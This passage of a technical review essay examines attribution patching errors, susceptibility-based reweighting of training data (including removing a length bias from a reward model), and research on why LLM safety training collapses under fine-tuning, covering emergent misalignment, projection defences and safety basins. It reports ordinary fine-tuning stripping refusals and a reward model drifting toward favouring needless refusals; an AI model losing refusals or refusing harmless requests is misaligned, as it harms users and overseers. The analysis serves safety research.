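| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |

One step reduced the error in every case except the name task in Pythia-410M, where the error more than doubled. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to patches that were too large for the expansion to be accurate. Five steps brought the error below its original value.

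The large errors that remain in the last three rows are harder to explain. With enough steps, the multi-step correction should converge to the exact effect, and so should integrated gradients, an older method that averages the gradient along the path from a to a + δ. But on Gemma-2-2B, the error of both methods stopped near 41%. On the name task in Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Part of the remaining error therefore probably has a cause other than linearization, perhaps a mismatch between the patch in the formula and the one in the experiment.

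For circuit discovery, the second-order correction matters most for heads near the cutoff. One GPT-2 head, which detects repeated names, ranks 7th of 144 by its exact effect on the name task. Attribution patching estimated its effect at 0.17 instead of 0.77 and ranked it 27th, so an analyst who measured only the top 20 heads in that ranking would have missed it. One second-order step raised the estimate to 0.40 and the rank to 12th. This head was an exception, since the top 20 from attribution patching contained 19 of the true top 20. Across all heads, the correction hardly changed the rank correlation with the exact effects.

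### Where the error comes from

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error arises in the rest of the network, not at the patched component. Consider an MLP neuron with input z and output a = f(z). By the chain rule,

d²M/dz² = M″(a) f′(z)² + M′(a) f″(z)

They compared the curvature of the whole network's response with the neuron's own curvature, f″(z). The network curvature was 2 to 66 times as large, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Using ½f″(z)δ² as the correction produced errors above 750%, which is worse than no correction. They argue that earlier fixes, which adjust only the calculation near the patched component, are therefore incomplete.

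But their results for neurons suggest that the local nonlinearity matters a great deal. Replacing a neuron's input z with z′ has the same true effect as replacing its output f(z) with f(z′). In Pythia-410M, however, the median error was 35% when they linearized from the input and 4% when they linearized from the output. Only the first estimate approximates f with a straight line, so most of its error comes from the neuron's activation function. The local correction may have failed because it leaves out the factor M′(a), and because a parabola describes f poorly over a large change.

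Zhang and Wang patch an attention head's output, which comes after the attention softmax, so the error there, unlike most of the error for neurons, comes from later parts of the network. For neurons, an analyst can avoid most of the error without extra computation by taking the gradient at the neuron's output, as Kramár and colleagues already did.

### Screening a thousand components

Zhang and Wang also use the second-order term to decide which estimates to trust. Their reliability score is

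R = |½ δᵀHδ| ÷ |∇M·δ|

When R is much smaller than 1, the curvature changes the estimate very little. When R is near 1, the curvature could reverse the estimate's sign. A rule that flags every estimate with R above 0.3 was tested on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. An estimate counted as bad if its relative error exceeded 50%. The rule flagged 40% of the estimates and caught 89% of the bad ones, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were bad. At these rates, the rule would flag about 400 of 1,000 components, of which about 144 would have bad estimates, and it would miss about 18 others with bad estimates.

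| | Bad estimate | Acceptable estimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 144 | 256 | 400 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 582 | 600 |
| Total | 162 | 838 | 1,000 |

An analyst who trusted only the unflagged estimates would reduce the share of bad ones from 16% to 3%, but would still have 18 bad estimates. Many of the bad estimates may be harmless, because a relative error of 50% is tiny in absolute terms when a component has almost no effect. The score distinguished good estimates from bad ones much better after Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects.

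These rates may not hold for another set of components. In a separate test on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of estimates. If 162 in 1,000 estimates were bad there too, the threshold could have caught at most 70 of them.

The score also takes a lot of compute. It includes the correction, ½δᵀHδ, so scoring every component means computing every one-step correction. The flags are useful mainly for deciding which components to measure exactly or to correct in several steps.

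Measuring components' effects exactly may be faster than scoring them with Hessian-vector products. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, timed both on Qwen3-8B and found that one Hessian-vector product took about as long as 15 exact measurements run in batches. At that rate, scoring 1,000 components one at a time would take as long as 15,000 exact measurements, but measuring every component would require only 1,000.

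Zhang and Wang describe a way to obtain all the corrections from a single Hessian-vector product by including every component's patch at once. The share for component i is then ½ Σⱼ δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ, where j runs over all components. This sum includes interactions with every other patch, but the effect of patching i alone involves only the j = i term. In Qwen3-8B on the name task, Zhang, Zheng and Wang found that a typical head's interaction terms had a combined size 77 times that of its own curvature when all 1,152 heads were included. An analyst would have to choose between a slow score for each component and a fast one that may not measure the effect of patching that component alone.

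### Correcting from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang propose using exact measurements to correct the estimates of components that nobody measures. On a single prompt, the errors of many components tend to have the same sign, so a small sample can reveal the typical error. In one layer of Gemma-2-9B, with 14,336 neurons, they allowed themselves 256 exact measurements:

- They ranked the neurons by the size of their estimates, divided the ranking into eight equal groups and measured 64 neurons drawn evenly from the groups.
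- They took the median difference between the exact effect and the estimate in this sample, and added it to the estimate of every unmeasured neuron.
- They spent the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

The method reduced the average error by 17% to 26% on three tasks, compared with the natural alternative of spending the same time measuring only the neurons with the largest estimates. The table shows results for two of these tasks on a smaller set of prompts, with the summed error as a percentage of the summed exact effects.

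| Method | Error, names | Seconds per layer, names | Error, facts | Seconds per layer, facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Measuring the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
| One second-order step on 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 | 1.76% | 18.7 |
| Five second-order steps on 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
| Sample, shift and measure | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
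| Measuring every neuron | 0% | 125 | 0% | 53 |

The five-step correction of 256 neurons took longer than measuring all 14,336 exactly, so there was no reason to use the correction, at least with this hardware and software.

The sample reduced the error only slightly in absolute terms, because attribution patching already had an error below 2%. Measuring the neurons with the largest estimated effects also found nearly all of the ten most influential ones. The correction is therefore more useful for estimating the sizes of many effects than for identifying the most influential neurons.

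The sample has to represent the unmeasured neurons. When Zhang and colleagues instead calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, the error on the name task was nearly twice as large as with no shift.

They also tried to learn each head's typical error from earlier prompts and use it to correct the estimate of the head's average effect on new ones. With 1,600 exact measurements for each model and task, this reduced the error on the fact task by 75% to 79% in two Qwen models, without any exact measurements on the new prompts. But it raised the error by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias, because they had measured each head mostly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and the error on those prompts may differ from the head's average error. Someone studying refusal could have the same problem if they learned corrections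 from plain harmful requests and applied them to jailbreaks.

Sparse-autoencoder latents may need less correction. Zhang and Wang tested about 2,500 latents in each of two GPT-2 layers on the name task, and the first-order estimates had a correlation of at least 0.9996 with the exact effects. Each latent is a single direction, so patching it usually changes the activation less than replacing a whole head's output does. The high correlation is encouraging for OpenAI's method, but Zhang and Wang measured the probability of one name in a small model, while OpenAI estimated effects on whole answers. A few hundred exact measurements on randomly chosen latents outside the top 100 would show whether the estimates are as accurate for those latents.

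## Predicting what a change of training data will do

The estimates so far predict what would happen if some training documents were removed. A developer who has found a fault in a model usually wants to work backwards from the fault to a change in the training data that would remove it. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) do this by inverting a matrix of sampled susceptibilities. Developers who rely on the method assume that retraining on the new data will fix the fault and leave the rest of the model unchanged. But susceptibilities are slopes at the original data, and a useful correction is often a large change, so the method depends heavily on the response being linear.

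### From a wanted change to new data

Let each row of a matrix χ stand for one observable, such as the loss on a benchmark or the average excess loss when only one attention head's weights vary. Let each column stand for a piece of training data. The entry χᵢⱼ is the susceptibility of observable i to extra weight on data j. If dh lists the changes in the data weights, linear response predicts that the observables change, up to a constant factor, by

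dμ = χ dh

Any matrix can be written as a sum of paired patterns:

χ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the data, and each u is a pattern across the observables, for instance a group of heads that respond together. The singular value σ is the strength of the link between them. The pseudo-inverse reverses each link separately:

dh = (u₁·dμ/σ₁) v₁ + (u₂·dμ/σ₂) v₂ + …

If linear response holds and the wanted change dμ is achievable, this is the smallest change of data that produces it.

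Dividing by σ is risky when σ is small. Suppose that two groups of documents affect two losses in almost the same way:

| | Extra weight on group A | Extra weight on group B |
|---|---|---|
| First loss | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Second loss | 0.99 | 1.01 |

The singular values are 2 for moving both losses together and 0.02 for moving them in opposite directions. Raising both losses by 0.1 requires adding 0.05 to the weight on each group. Raising the first loss by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 requires adding 5 to the weight on A and subtracting 5 from the weight on B.

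Now suppose the sampler makes an error of 0.015, or about 1.5%, in every entry and returns 0.995 on the diagonal and 1.005 elsewhere. The answer for raising both losses is still 0.05. For moving them apart, the pseudo-inverse now gives 10 less on A and 10 more on B. That change would lower the first loss by 0.2 and raise the second by 0.2, which is twice the intended effect and in the opposite direction.

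Adding a constant c to the squared singular values limits the damage because it replaces 1/σ with σ/(σ² + c). With c = 0.01, the change computed from the faulty matrix would be only about 0.1 in each group, too small to do much harm or good. *Patterning in Practice* repeats Elliott and Murfet's warning that the pseudo-inverse of a good estimate of χ may not be a good estimate of the true pseudo-inverse. It also repeats their remedy of adding such a constant, but its own experiments use the plain pseudo-inverse.

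### Choosing what a small transformer learns

Wang and Murfet first tried to control the induction circuit in a language model with 3 million parameters. They already knew that the second-strongest pattern in the model's susceptibilities linked this circuit to repeated sequences in the text. If the desired change is a single u, the formula reduces to reweighting the data along the matching v. They multiplied the weight of the tokens most strongly linked to the circuit by 0, 1, 2 or 4 throughout training, and trained four models with each setting.

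The circuit almost never formed with a weight of 0, and it formed earlier with weights of 2 and 4. Models with a weight of 4 often had three induction heads instead of the usual one or two. This confirms the direction of the effect, but Wang and Murfet did not predict its size. The result is also unsurprising, since a model that gets no training signal from repeated sequences is unlikely to learn to continue them. Wang and Murfet also did not compare their weights with a simple rule that reweights repeated sequences, or with weights computed from gradients. Estimating enough susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model once.

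Their other experiment is a better test. It used small transformers that classify strings of brackets as correctly nested or not. The training data leave out strings such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a model can get every training example right by checking the nesting or just by counting brackets. The withheld strings show which rule it learned, because a model that only counts accepts them.

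Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training examples affected the local learning coefficient λ of models that had learned each of two rules. Among solutions with equal loss, a Bayesian posterior favours the one with lower λ, so data that raise λ for one rule should lead training to the other. They looked for examples whose susceptibilities differed greatly between the two rules and wrote programs to generate more like them. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two extra brackets of one type and satisfy a further condition on their order.

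They then retrained 100 models on each dataset, using ten initializations and ten data orders.

| Training data | Predicted effect on λ | Measured effect on λ | Mean accuracy on withheld strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Rises for nesting | Rises for nesting, hardly changes for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Rises for counting | Falls for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

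Both datasets changed the learned rule in the intended direction. With the "almost nested" strings, all 100 models learned to count. This result is impressive because someone without the susceptibilities might have guessed that near misses would teach a model to check nesting more carefully.

The prediction for the "almost equal" strings had the wrong sign for λ, and the intervention worked only because λ fell even further for nesting. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in training data was too large for linear response. The generated strings replaced 36,600 of the 200,000 training examples in one dataset and more in the other. Wang and Murfet estimate that this made "almost nested" strings about 70 times as frequent. Some of the error may also come from the programs that generated the strings, which captured only the features that the researchers noticed in the extreme examples.

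### Removing a bias from a reward model

A reward model scores answers, and developers train other models to get high scores from it. If it gives higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, the models trained on it learn to write them. *Patterning in Practice* tries to remove this bias from a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B and trained on about 75,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labeled as preferred.

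The observables are losses on three kinds of comparison in the RM-Bench benchmark. In Easy comparisons the better answer is longer or more formatted, in Hard comparisons it is plainer, and in Normal comparisons the styles match. A biased model does well on Easy and badly on Hard. The researchers set a target of higher loss on Easy and lower loss on Hard, then used the pseudo-inverse to compute a weight for every training pair. A multiplier α set the strength of the change. They tried several targets and strengths, and chose among them partly by the results after retraining.

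The published α and sampler settings are enough to calculate the change in loss that linear response predicts. For two of the targets, the table compares this prediction with the change in accuracy, in percentage points averaged over five seeds. RewardBench 2 is a separate benchmark.

| | Easy | Normal | Hard | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker change: predicted loss | +1.6 | −0.4 | −0.8 | – |
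| Weaker change: observed accuracy | −6.8 | −0.8 | +9.2 | −0.2 |
| Stronger change: predicted loss | +2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 | – |
| Stronger change: observed accuracy | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 | −1.4 |

The reweighting reduced the bias. With the stronger reweighting, accuracy on Hard rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, while average accuracy across the three kinds of comparison hardly changed.

The sizes of the accuracy changes fit the predictions poorly. On Hard, the predicted change is 2.5 times as large for the stronger target, but the gain in accuracy is only 1.5 times as large. On Easy, the predicted change is 1.25 times as large and the drop in accuracy is twice as large. Accuracy on Normal fell slightly, although the target was a lower loss there. This comparison is rough because accuracy need not follow loss exactly, and the paper doesn't report the losses after retraining. But some of the predictions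 are implausible even without those losses. The loss cannot go below zero, and a model that favors neither answer in any pair has a loss of 0.69, so the loss could fall by 2.0 only if the model was confidently wrong to begin with.

The paper acknowledges that it works far outside the linear regime. At the stronger setting, the weights had a standard deviation of 0.56 around a mean of 0.97, and 5.3% of them were negative. For pairs with negative weights, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, which only approximates what the formula prescribes. If the model scores the preferred answer higher by f, swapping multiplies the size of the gradient by eᶠ, so at f = 2 the gradient is about seven times as large as it should be. The paper therefore takes the direction of the change from linear response, and treats the usefulness of that direction for a change this large as an experimental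 finding.

### Side effects and a finer target

The stronger change also made the model worse at judging answers to harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. For these questions, the model should prefer a helpful answer to a refusal. Its accuracy on the Easy comparisons of this type fell from 96.3% to 52.2%, so a chatbot trained with this reward model might learn to refuse too often.

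The researchers traced most of the damage to 2,112 training pairs in which people had preferred a long, helpful answer to a short refusal. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27, and more than a quarter of the weights were negative. Resetting all 2,112 weights to 1 and retraining reduced the drop from 44.1 points to 13.3 without weakening the improvement on Hard. The weights therefore helped the researchers find the cause of the side effect, but only after retraining had revealed the side effect itself.

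They then set a separate target for each of five question types, asking for the loss to rise on Easy and fall on Hard by the same amount.

| Type of question | Predicted change in loss, each way | Easy accuracy | Hard accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2.1 | −2.0 | +12.1 |
| Code | 2.8 | −2.1 | +2.1 |
| Mathematics | 1.4 | −17.2 | +22.7 |
| Harmful requests | 1.4 | −0.9 | +0.8 |
| Harmless requests that sound dangerous | 1.4 | −1.7 | +9.8 |

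This avoided the collapse on harmless requests, but accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by 4.3 points. The sizes of the changes again did not match the predictions. Code had the largest predicted change but showed no clear effect, while mathematics changed the most, though its predicted change was half as large. Accuracy on harmful requests was already 97%, which left little room to improve, but accuracy on Hard code comparisons started at only 29%. A developer could use this method to find promising changes to the data, but would still have to retrain and test each one to learn its effect.

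### What the baselines leave open

In a single run, the researchers also reweighted pairs by the difference in length between the two answers. This overcorrected, giving 72.0% accuracy on Hard and 46.3% on Easy, and lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 9.4 points. They matched the overall scale of these weights to their own method's instead of tuning it, so a milder length correction might do better. They also quote results from SteerRM, which suppresses formatting features inside a reward model without retraining. Its best gains on Hard were 10.3 and 13.2 points, on different reward models.

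They did not try a gradient-based method, so the results don't show that sampling was necessary. Their sampler used γ = 50,000 and t = 300, which is equivalent to a damping of 167. If most of the model's curvatures are well below 167, the susceptibilities should be close to plain dot products of gradients, up to a constant. Computing those would take one gradient per observable and one per training pair, whereas the sampling took about 2,000 hours on B200 processors.

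*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* includes a gradient comparison. The researchers trained a transformer with 15 million parameters to predict patterns of filled squares on a 16 × 16 grid, row by row from the bottom. They generated the patterns by filling each square with probability p, which ranged from 0.35 to 0.6, and discarded any pattern without a connected path of filled squares from bottom to top.

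They wanted to know which values of p would best help the model learn about paths. The susceptibility of the total loss did not help, because it mostly reflected how well the model had adjusted to different values of p. They therefore measured the susceptibility of the loss on critical squares alone, meaning those that had to be filled for a path to remain possible. This susceptibility was always positive and was larger at low p, which they took to mean that the model would learn faster from sparse grids. When they retrained the model, tilting the data toward low p did speed up learning, and tilting it toward high p slowed learning.

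Three simpler measures were less clear:

- The loss did not rise or fall steadily with p.
- The size of the gradient was noisy.
- The dot product between the gradient at each p and the gradient of the loss on critical squares put the values of p in a consistent order, but it changed sign twice while the model was learning about paths.

So the gradient dot product contained some of the same information. As in the other studies, retraining tested only the direction of the effect. Treating a susceptibility as a speed of learning is also an interpretation, since the formula concerns an average loss under the posterior.

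The paper's more general contribution is to estimate the susceptibility separately at each p, using a posterior based on the data for that p, instead of only at the training mixture. Slopes at several points can correct a straight-line extrapolation. In the earlier one-weight example, the best weight was 9h/(1 + 8h), and the slope of 9 at h = 0 predicted a shift of 0.9 at h = 0.1 instead of the true 0.5. The slopes at h = 0.05 and h = 0.1 are about 4.6 and 2.8. Combining the three slopes by Simpson's rule, which counts the middle slope four times as much as each of the others, predicts 0.50. Doing this for a network, which the paper does not attempt, would mean sampling again at each h, with a pull toward w₀ weak enough for the posterior to follow the moving minimum.

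### Training does not sample a posterior

All these slopes describe a posterior, but training starts from particular weights and takes a limited number of steps. Even a perfect estimate of how the posterior responds to new data could therefore mispredict the result of retraining.

In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the weights that training reaches depend on the starting point, but the posterior does not. If training follows the gradient of (ab − 1)² in very small steps, a and b change at the rates −2(ab − 1)b and −2(ab − 1)a. These rates keep a² − b² constant, so training that starts at a = 2, b = 0 ends near a = 2.06, b = 0.49, while training that starts with a = b > 0 ends at a = b = 1.

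Every endpoint in this network computes the same function, but the endpoints in the bracket experiment behave differently from one another. If two solutions have equal loss and their learning coefficients differ by 1, the posterior odds between them are about n to 1 for n training examples, ignoring lower-order terms. With 200,000 examples, nearly every draw from the posterior should implement the same rule. But some of Wang and Murfet's trained models learned to check nesting and others learned to count, depending on the initial weights and the order of the data.

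Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2026) offer a theoretical reply for the late stages of training in *Almost Bayesian*, which models long runs of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) as diffusion through a porous material. They conclude that, under reasonable settings, the local steady state of SGD is effectively a tempered posterior, adjusted for which weights SGD can reach. This supports using a posterior near the trained weights. But their result assumes that a steady state exists and covers only plain SGD, while most language models use other optimizers and may stop training well before any steady state. A local result also doesn't determine which of several solutions training will reach.

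Wang and Murfet reply with experiments. They call the match between SGD and the posterior a hypothesis, and count their successful interventions as evidence for it. The transfer results in *Patterning in Practice* also support the method. Weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model raised accuracy on Hard by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one, so the useful part of the estimate can't depend much on the path of one training run. In a Llama model, however, the gain was only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6). Successful interventions are also limited evidence about posteriors, because a gradient-based method might have chosen similar weights.

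### An agent with known stages of learning

*Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on an agent whose learning stages were already known. The agent is a mouse looking for cheese on a grid, and in 40% of episodes the cheese is in the top-left corner. The mouse first moves up or left at random, then learns to head for the corner, and finally learns to go to the cheese wherever it is. Here the susceptibilities measure the effect of starting more episodes from a given position, and the shortfall from the best possible reward replaces the loss.

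In the first stage, the mouse ignores what it sees, but the susceptibilities still separated positions where moving up and left could reach the cheese from those where it could not. They also distinguished a small group with the cheese one square from the corner and the mouse along a nearby wall. Elliott and colleagues suspected that these positions help the mouse progress from the second stage to the third, so they removed them from training. Of 100 agents trained without them, 67 reached the final stage, compared with 89 of 100 when the researchers removed other positions and 96 of 105 when they removed none.

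This is evidence that sampling around an early checkpoint can identify data that matter much later in training. The positions helped but were not essential, since two thirds of the agents succeeded without them.

In another experiment that supports the objection, they placed the cheese uniformly at random, so no direction was special. In 79% of 101 runs, one or two of the four compass directions still had clearly lower susceptibilities than the diagonal positions, and the directions differed between runs. These differences were accidents of each run, so an analyst who sampled around only one agent could mistake them for an effect of the data.

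### Measuring the response by training on

Researchers can avoid the posterior by changing something at a checkpoint and continuing to train. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, did this with a one-layer transformer that learns addition modulo 97. Truong tripled the weight decay for 200 steps and compared the later test loss with that of a copy trained on the same batches without the change. Truong repeated this three times at each of 114 checkpoints to measure how much of the response depended on the checkpoint and how much was due to chance.

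Differences between checkpoints accounted for 93% of the variance in the response after 500 steps, 59% after 1,000 and 53% after 2,000. These figures allow for differences between whole runs. After 2,000 steps, even a perfect prediction of each checkpoint's average response would therefore explain only about half of the variance in single continuations. This limit would apply to any estimate made at the checkpoint, including gradients and posterior samples.

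Truong also tried to predict the response from 15 measurements of the weights, activations and gradients. The measurements helped predict how a checkpoint's response differed from the average for its own run, but they did not reliably identify checkpoints in different runs that would respond alike. Matching checkpoints by these measurements reduced the difference in response by 16%, but 30% of control tests with shuffled measurements did at least as well. The measurements did not include sampled susceptibilities.

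The experiment doesn't test patterning directly, because it changed the optimizer and not the data. The same design would work with a brief change in the data weights. Researchers could then compare the measured response with the predictions of a sampled susceptibility and a gradient dot product from the same checkpoint.

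## How safety training responds to changed weights

A developer who reweights training data can test the retrained model before releasing it. But once a model's weights are public, or customers can fine-tune it, other people decide what further training it gets. The developer would then like to know in advance whether the model will still refuse harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning, for example on mathematics problems.

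Safety training often does not survive changes to a model's weights. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training until it answered none of the harmful requests in a test set. After a short fine-tuning run on ordinary instructions, it answered 60% of them. The same fine-tuning did less damage to other abilities. A version trained on science questions dropped from 91% to 77% accuracy. Nobody can test every fine-tuned version of a model, so researchers try to predict such losses from the aligned weights.

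### The argument from orthogonality

Let U(w) be the divergence between the aligned model's answers to harmful requests and those of a copy with weights w. It is zero at the aligned weights w₀, so for a small displacement δ

U(w₀ + δ) ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F is the Fisher matrix on those requests. Suppose that nearly all the curvature in F lies in a few directions. An update at right angles to them then leaves U almost unchanged. In a large model, most updates should be of this kind. If 1,000 of 8 billion directions matter for safety, a random update has on average one part in 8 million of its squared length in them.

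Some defences build on this argument by removing the safety-relevant component from each gradient. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* that the argument applies only to the start of training. Even if the first step avoids the sensitive directions, later steps can turn towards them.

Two weights are enough to show this. Let the fine-tuning loss be ½(x − 1)² + ½(y − x)² and the safety loss be 50y², so only y affects the safety loss. Training starts at x = y = 0, where the fine-tuning loss has a slope of −1 in x and 0 in y. With a step size of 0.1, gradient descent gives the following values.

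| Step | x | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 2.3 |
| After convergence | 1 | 1 | 50 |

The first step does not increase the safety loss. But the fine-tuning Hessian has an entry that links x and y, so once x has moved, the fine-tuning loss also slopes in y. With very small steps, y grows like t²/2, where t is the time since training began, and the safety loss grows like 12.5t⁴.

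The error comes from assuming that training keeps going in its initial direction. Both losses here are exact parabolas, so approximating them as parabolas adds no error. Springer and colleagues attribute the drift to curved, non-Euclidean geometry, but in this example an ordinary Hessian in ordinary coordinates is enough to produce it.

A projection defence works in this example. If the developer removes the y component from every gradient, y stays at 0 and the model stays safe. However, the model fits the new task less well, because x stops at ½ and the fine-tuning loss stops at ¼ instead of 0. In a real network, the sensitive directions may rotate during training, and a projection computed once would then no longer match them.

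### Checking the fourth-power law

Springer and colleagues generalize this pattern to what they call the alignment instability condition. It has three parts:

- A few directions hold nearly all the safety curvature.
- The initial fine-tuning gradient g has almost no component in those directions.
- The vector Hg, where H is the fine-tuning Hessian, does have a component in them, with a size of at least γ when weighted by F.

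Hg describes how the gradient changes as training follows it, so the last part expresses the link between x and y. These conditions imply that the safety loss grows at least in proportion to γ²t⁴ early in training.

The written proof does not quite establish this. It bounds the safety loss from below by a term in t⁴ minus an error of order t³. For small t the error is larger, so the bound can be negative and guarantees nothing. The gap can be partly closed if F has exactly zero curvature along g. The t³ term must then vanish, because otherwise the divergence would be negative on one side of w₀. But other t⁴ terms remain, and they could offset the one in the theorem. The main proof also assumes that the aligned model's answers match the ideal ones exactly, which real safety training does not achieve.

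The degradation that Springer and colleagues call structurally inevitable is inevitable only where γ is large enough, and they did not measure γ for any model. A direct test on a small model looks feasible, although they describe the calculation as computationally prohibitive. For one fine-tuning dataset, Hg is a single Hessian-vector product, and its F-weighted size is an average of squared dot products with gradients on safety data.

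Their experiments test other parts of the theory. They estimated the matrix F from 100 safe answers and found that a few directions dominated it. An estimate that uses one gradient per answer can have at most 100 non-zero curvatures, whatever the true matrix looks like, so some of this concentration comes from the sample size.

They then fine-tuned two models, with 1.7 and 3 billion parameters, on seven datasets, and calculated an overlap score ΔᵀFΔ from each finished weight change Δ. A second language model graded the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. With full fine-tuning, the overlap score mostly separated datasets that did a lot of damage from those that did little. It missed one damaging dataset, a selection of ordinary instructions that raised the 3-billion-parameter model's harmfulness from 1.11 to 3.70. With LoRA, the score did not clearly track harmfulness. Two of the LoRA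 runs did not increase harmfulness, which seems to contradict the paper's statement that every fine-tuning run did.

A developer can calculate the overlap score only after fine-tuning, because it depends on the finished update. The score measures how far the model moved in sensitive directions, but not whether curvature caused that movement. It also grows with the square of the update's size, so comparing updates of equal size would better test whether direction matters.

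### Real gradients are not random

The theory assumes that fine-tuning gradients start out nearly orthogonal to whatever matters for safety. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured something close to this in a 14-billion-parameter model with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. The quantity of interest was the difference in log-probability between misaligned and aligned answers to such questions.

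The first training step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.019 with the direction that raises this difference, compared with about 0.000003 for a random direction. The overlap was small but thousands of times larger than chance, so a first-order effect could matter before curvature does. Ordinary chat data had a slightly larger cosine, 0.023, so overlap alone does not identify dangerous data.

The first step's estimate also predicted actual changes up to 375 steps later fairly well, with a correlation of 0.77 to 0.80 across groups of prompts. Most of that correlation reflected how easily each prompt's answers shift under any fine-tuning. Presenting the same code as teaching material also raised the difference, and models trained on that version gave misaligned answers at least as often as those trained on the plain insecure code.

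Nadaf then tried two defences based on the same set of directions, found in the model before fine-tuning. Removing the directions from the activations throughout training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0%, but the model failed to learn the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. Removing them from the weight gradients made almost no difference (26.6% against 26.7%). Training can evidently reach the same activations in other ways despite a first-order constraint on the weights.

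Guo and colleagues tested a related idea, choosing fine-tuning examples whose gradients conflict least with safety. With one method of ranking the examples, the aligned model described above answered 55% of harmful requests after training on low-conflict examples, compared with 63% after random ones. With another, it answered 71% after low-conflict examples, more than after random ones. Filtering data by its initial gradient was therefore not enough to keep the model refusing harmful requests.

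There may also be no separate set of safety directions to protect. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) identified the main directions of the weight change from safety training in five models. They fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then removed those directions from the fine-tuning update. Harmfulness and mathematical ability fell together, and ability fell faster than when they removed random directions. They defined the directions by the size of the weight change, not by curvature, so the result does not rule out a subspace defined by F. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning updates overlap with refusal-related directions and also displace them.

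### Curvature that changes during fine-tuning

Even a good estimate of F at the aligned weights may become inaccurate once fine-tuning changes them. Guo and colleagues found that in one MLP matrix of the last layer, the largest safety curvature rose 11.2-fold during the short fine-tuning run, while the largest curvature for science questions rose only 1.2-fold. They conclude that fine-tuning makes the model's final step fragile, where it goes from recognizing a harmful request to refusing it.

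The increase in curvature may be a result of the lost refusals, though, rather than their cause. Guo and colleagues computed curvature from gradients on fixed refusal texts. These gradients are small when the model gives the refusal a high probability, and they grow as that probability falls. This effect would not explain why curvature in the middle layers kept decreasing.

The patching experiment has a similar weakness. Copying the aligned model's last-layer activation into the fine-tuned model restored 96.9% of its preference for refusing. Only a normalization and the output matrix come after that point, so the patch replaces nearly everything that determines the next token and would have a large effect wherever the damage had occurred.

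The results on defences are more useful to a developer. After the short run, the model answered 60% of harmful requests with ordinary fine-tuning, 11% with LoRA and 42% with sharpness-aware training, which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss. With 5,000 examples, the figures were 68%, 31% and 49%. Refusals were also easy to restore. After the short run, ten safety examples brought the share of harmful requests answered back to zero.

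### Safety basins

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, instead moved the weights of four open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters by a finite amount. They drew a random direction, scaled it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and moved the model along it by a fraction α between −0.5 and 0.5. At each point they counted how many of 80 harmful requests the model answered.

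In every model, refusals held steady over a range of α and then collapsed abruptly. Peng and colleagues call this range the safety basin. The derivative at α = 0 would be close to zero, and neither it nor a parabola fitted there would show where the basin ends.

Some of the edge's sharpness may come from how safety was measured. The models always chose the most probable token, so a refusal changes only when another token becomes more probable than the refusal token. Suppose the refusal token's raw score leads by 5 at the centre, and the lead shrinks by 25 for each unit of α. The model refuses until α = 0.2 and then stops, even though the lead has been falling steadily. Recording the lead would show the decline before the model stops refusing.

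The VISAGE score summarizes such a plot. If S(α) is the percentage of harmful requests the model answers, the score is the average of 100 − S(α) over the sampled points where S(α) is below 100. A higher score is meant to indicate that the model will stay safer after fine-tuning.

| Model | VISAGE | Harmful requests answered by the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 90.4 | 0.38% |
| Llama 2 7B | 85.3 | 0.19% |
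| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 82.0 | 1.15% |
| Vicuna 7B v1.5 | 77.4 | 2.5% |

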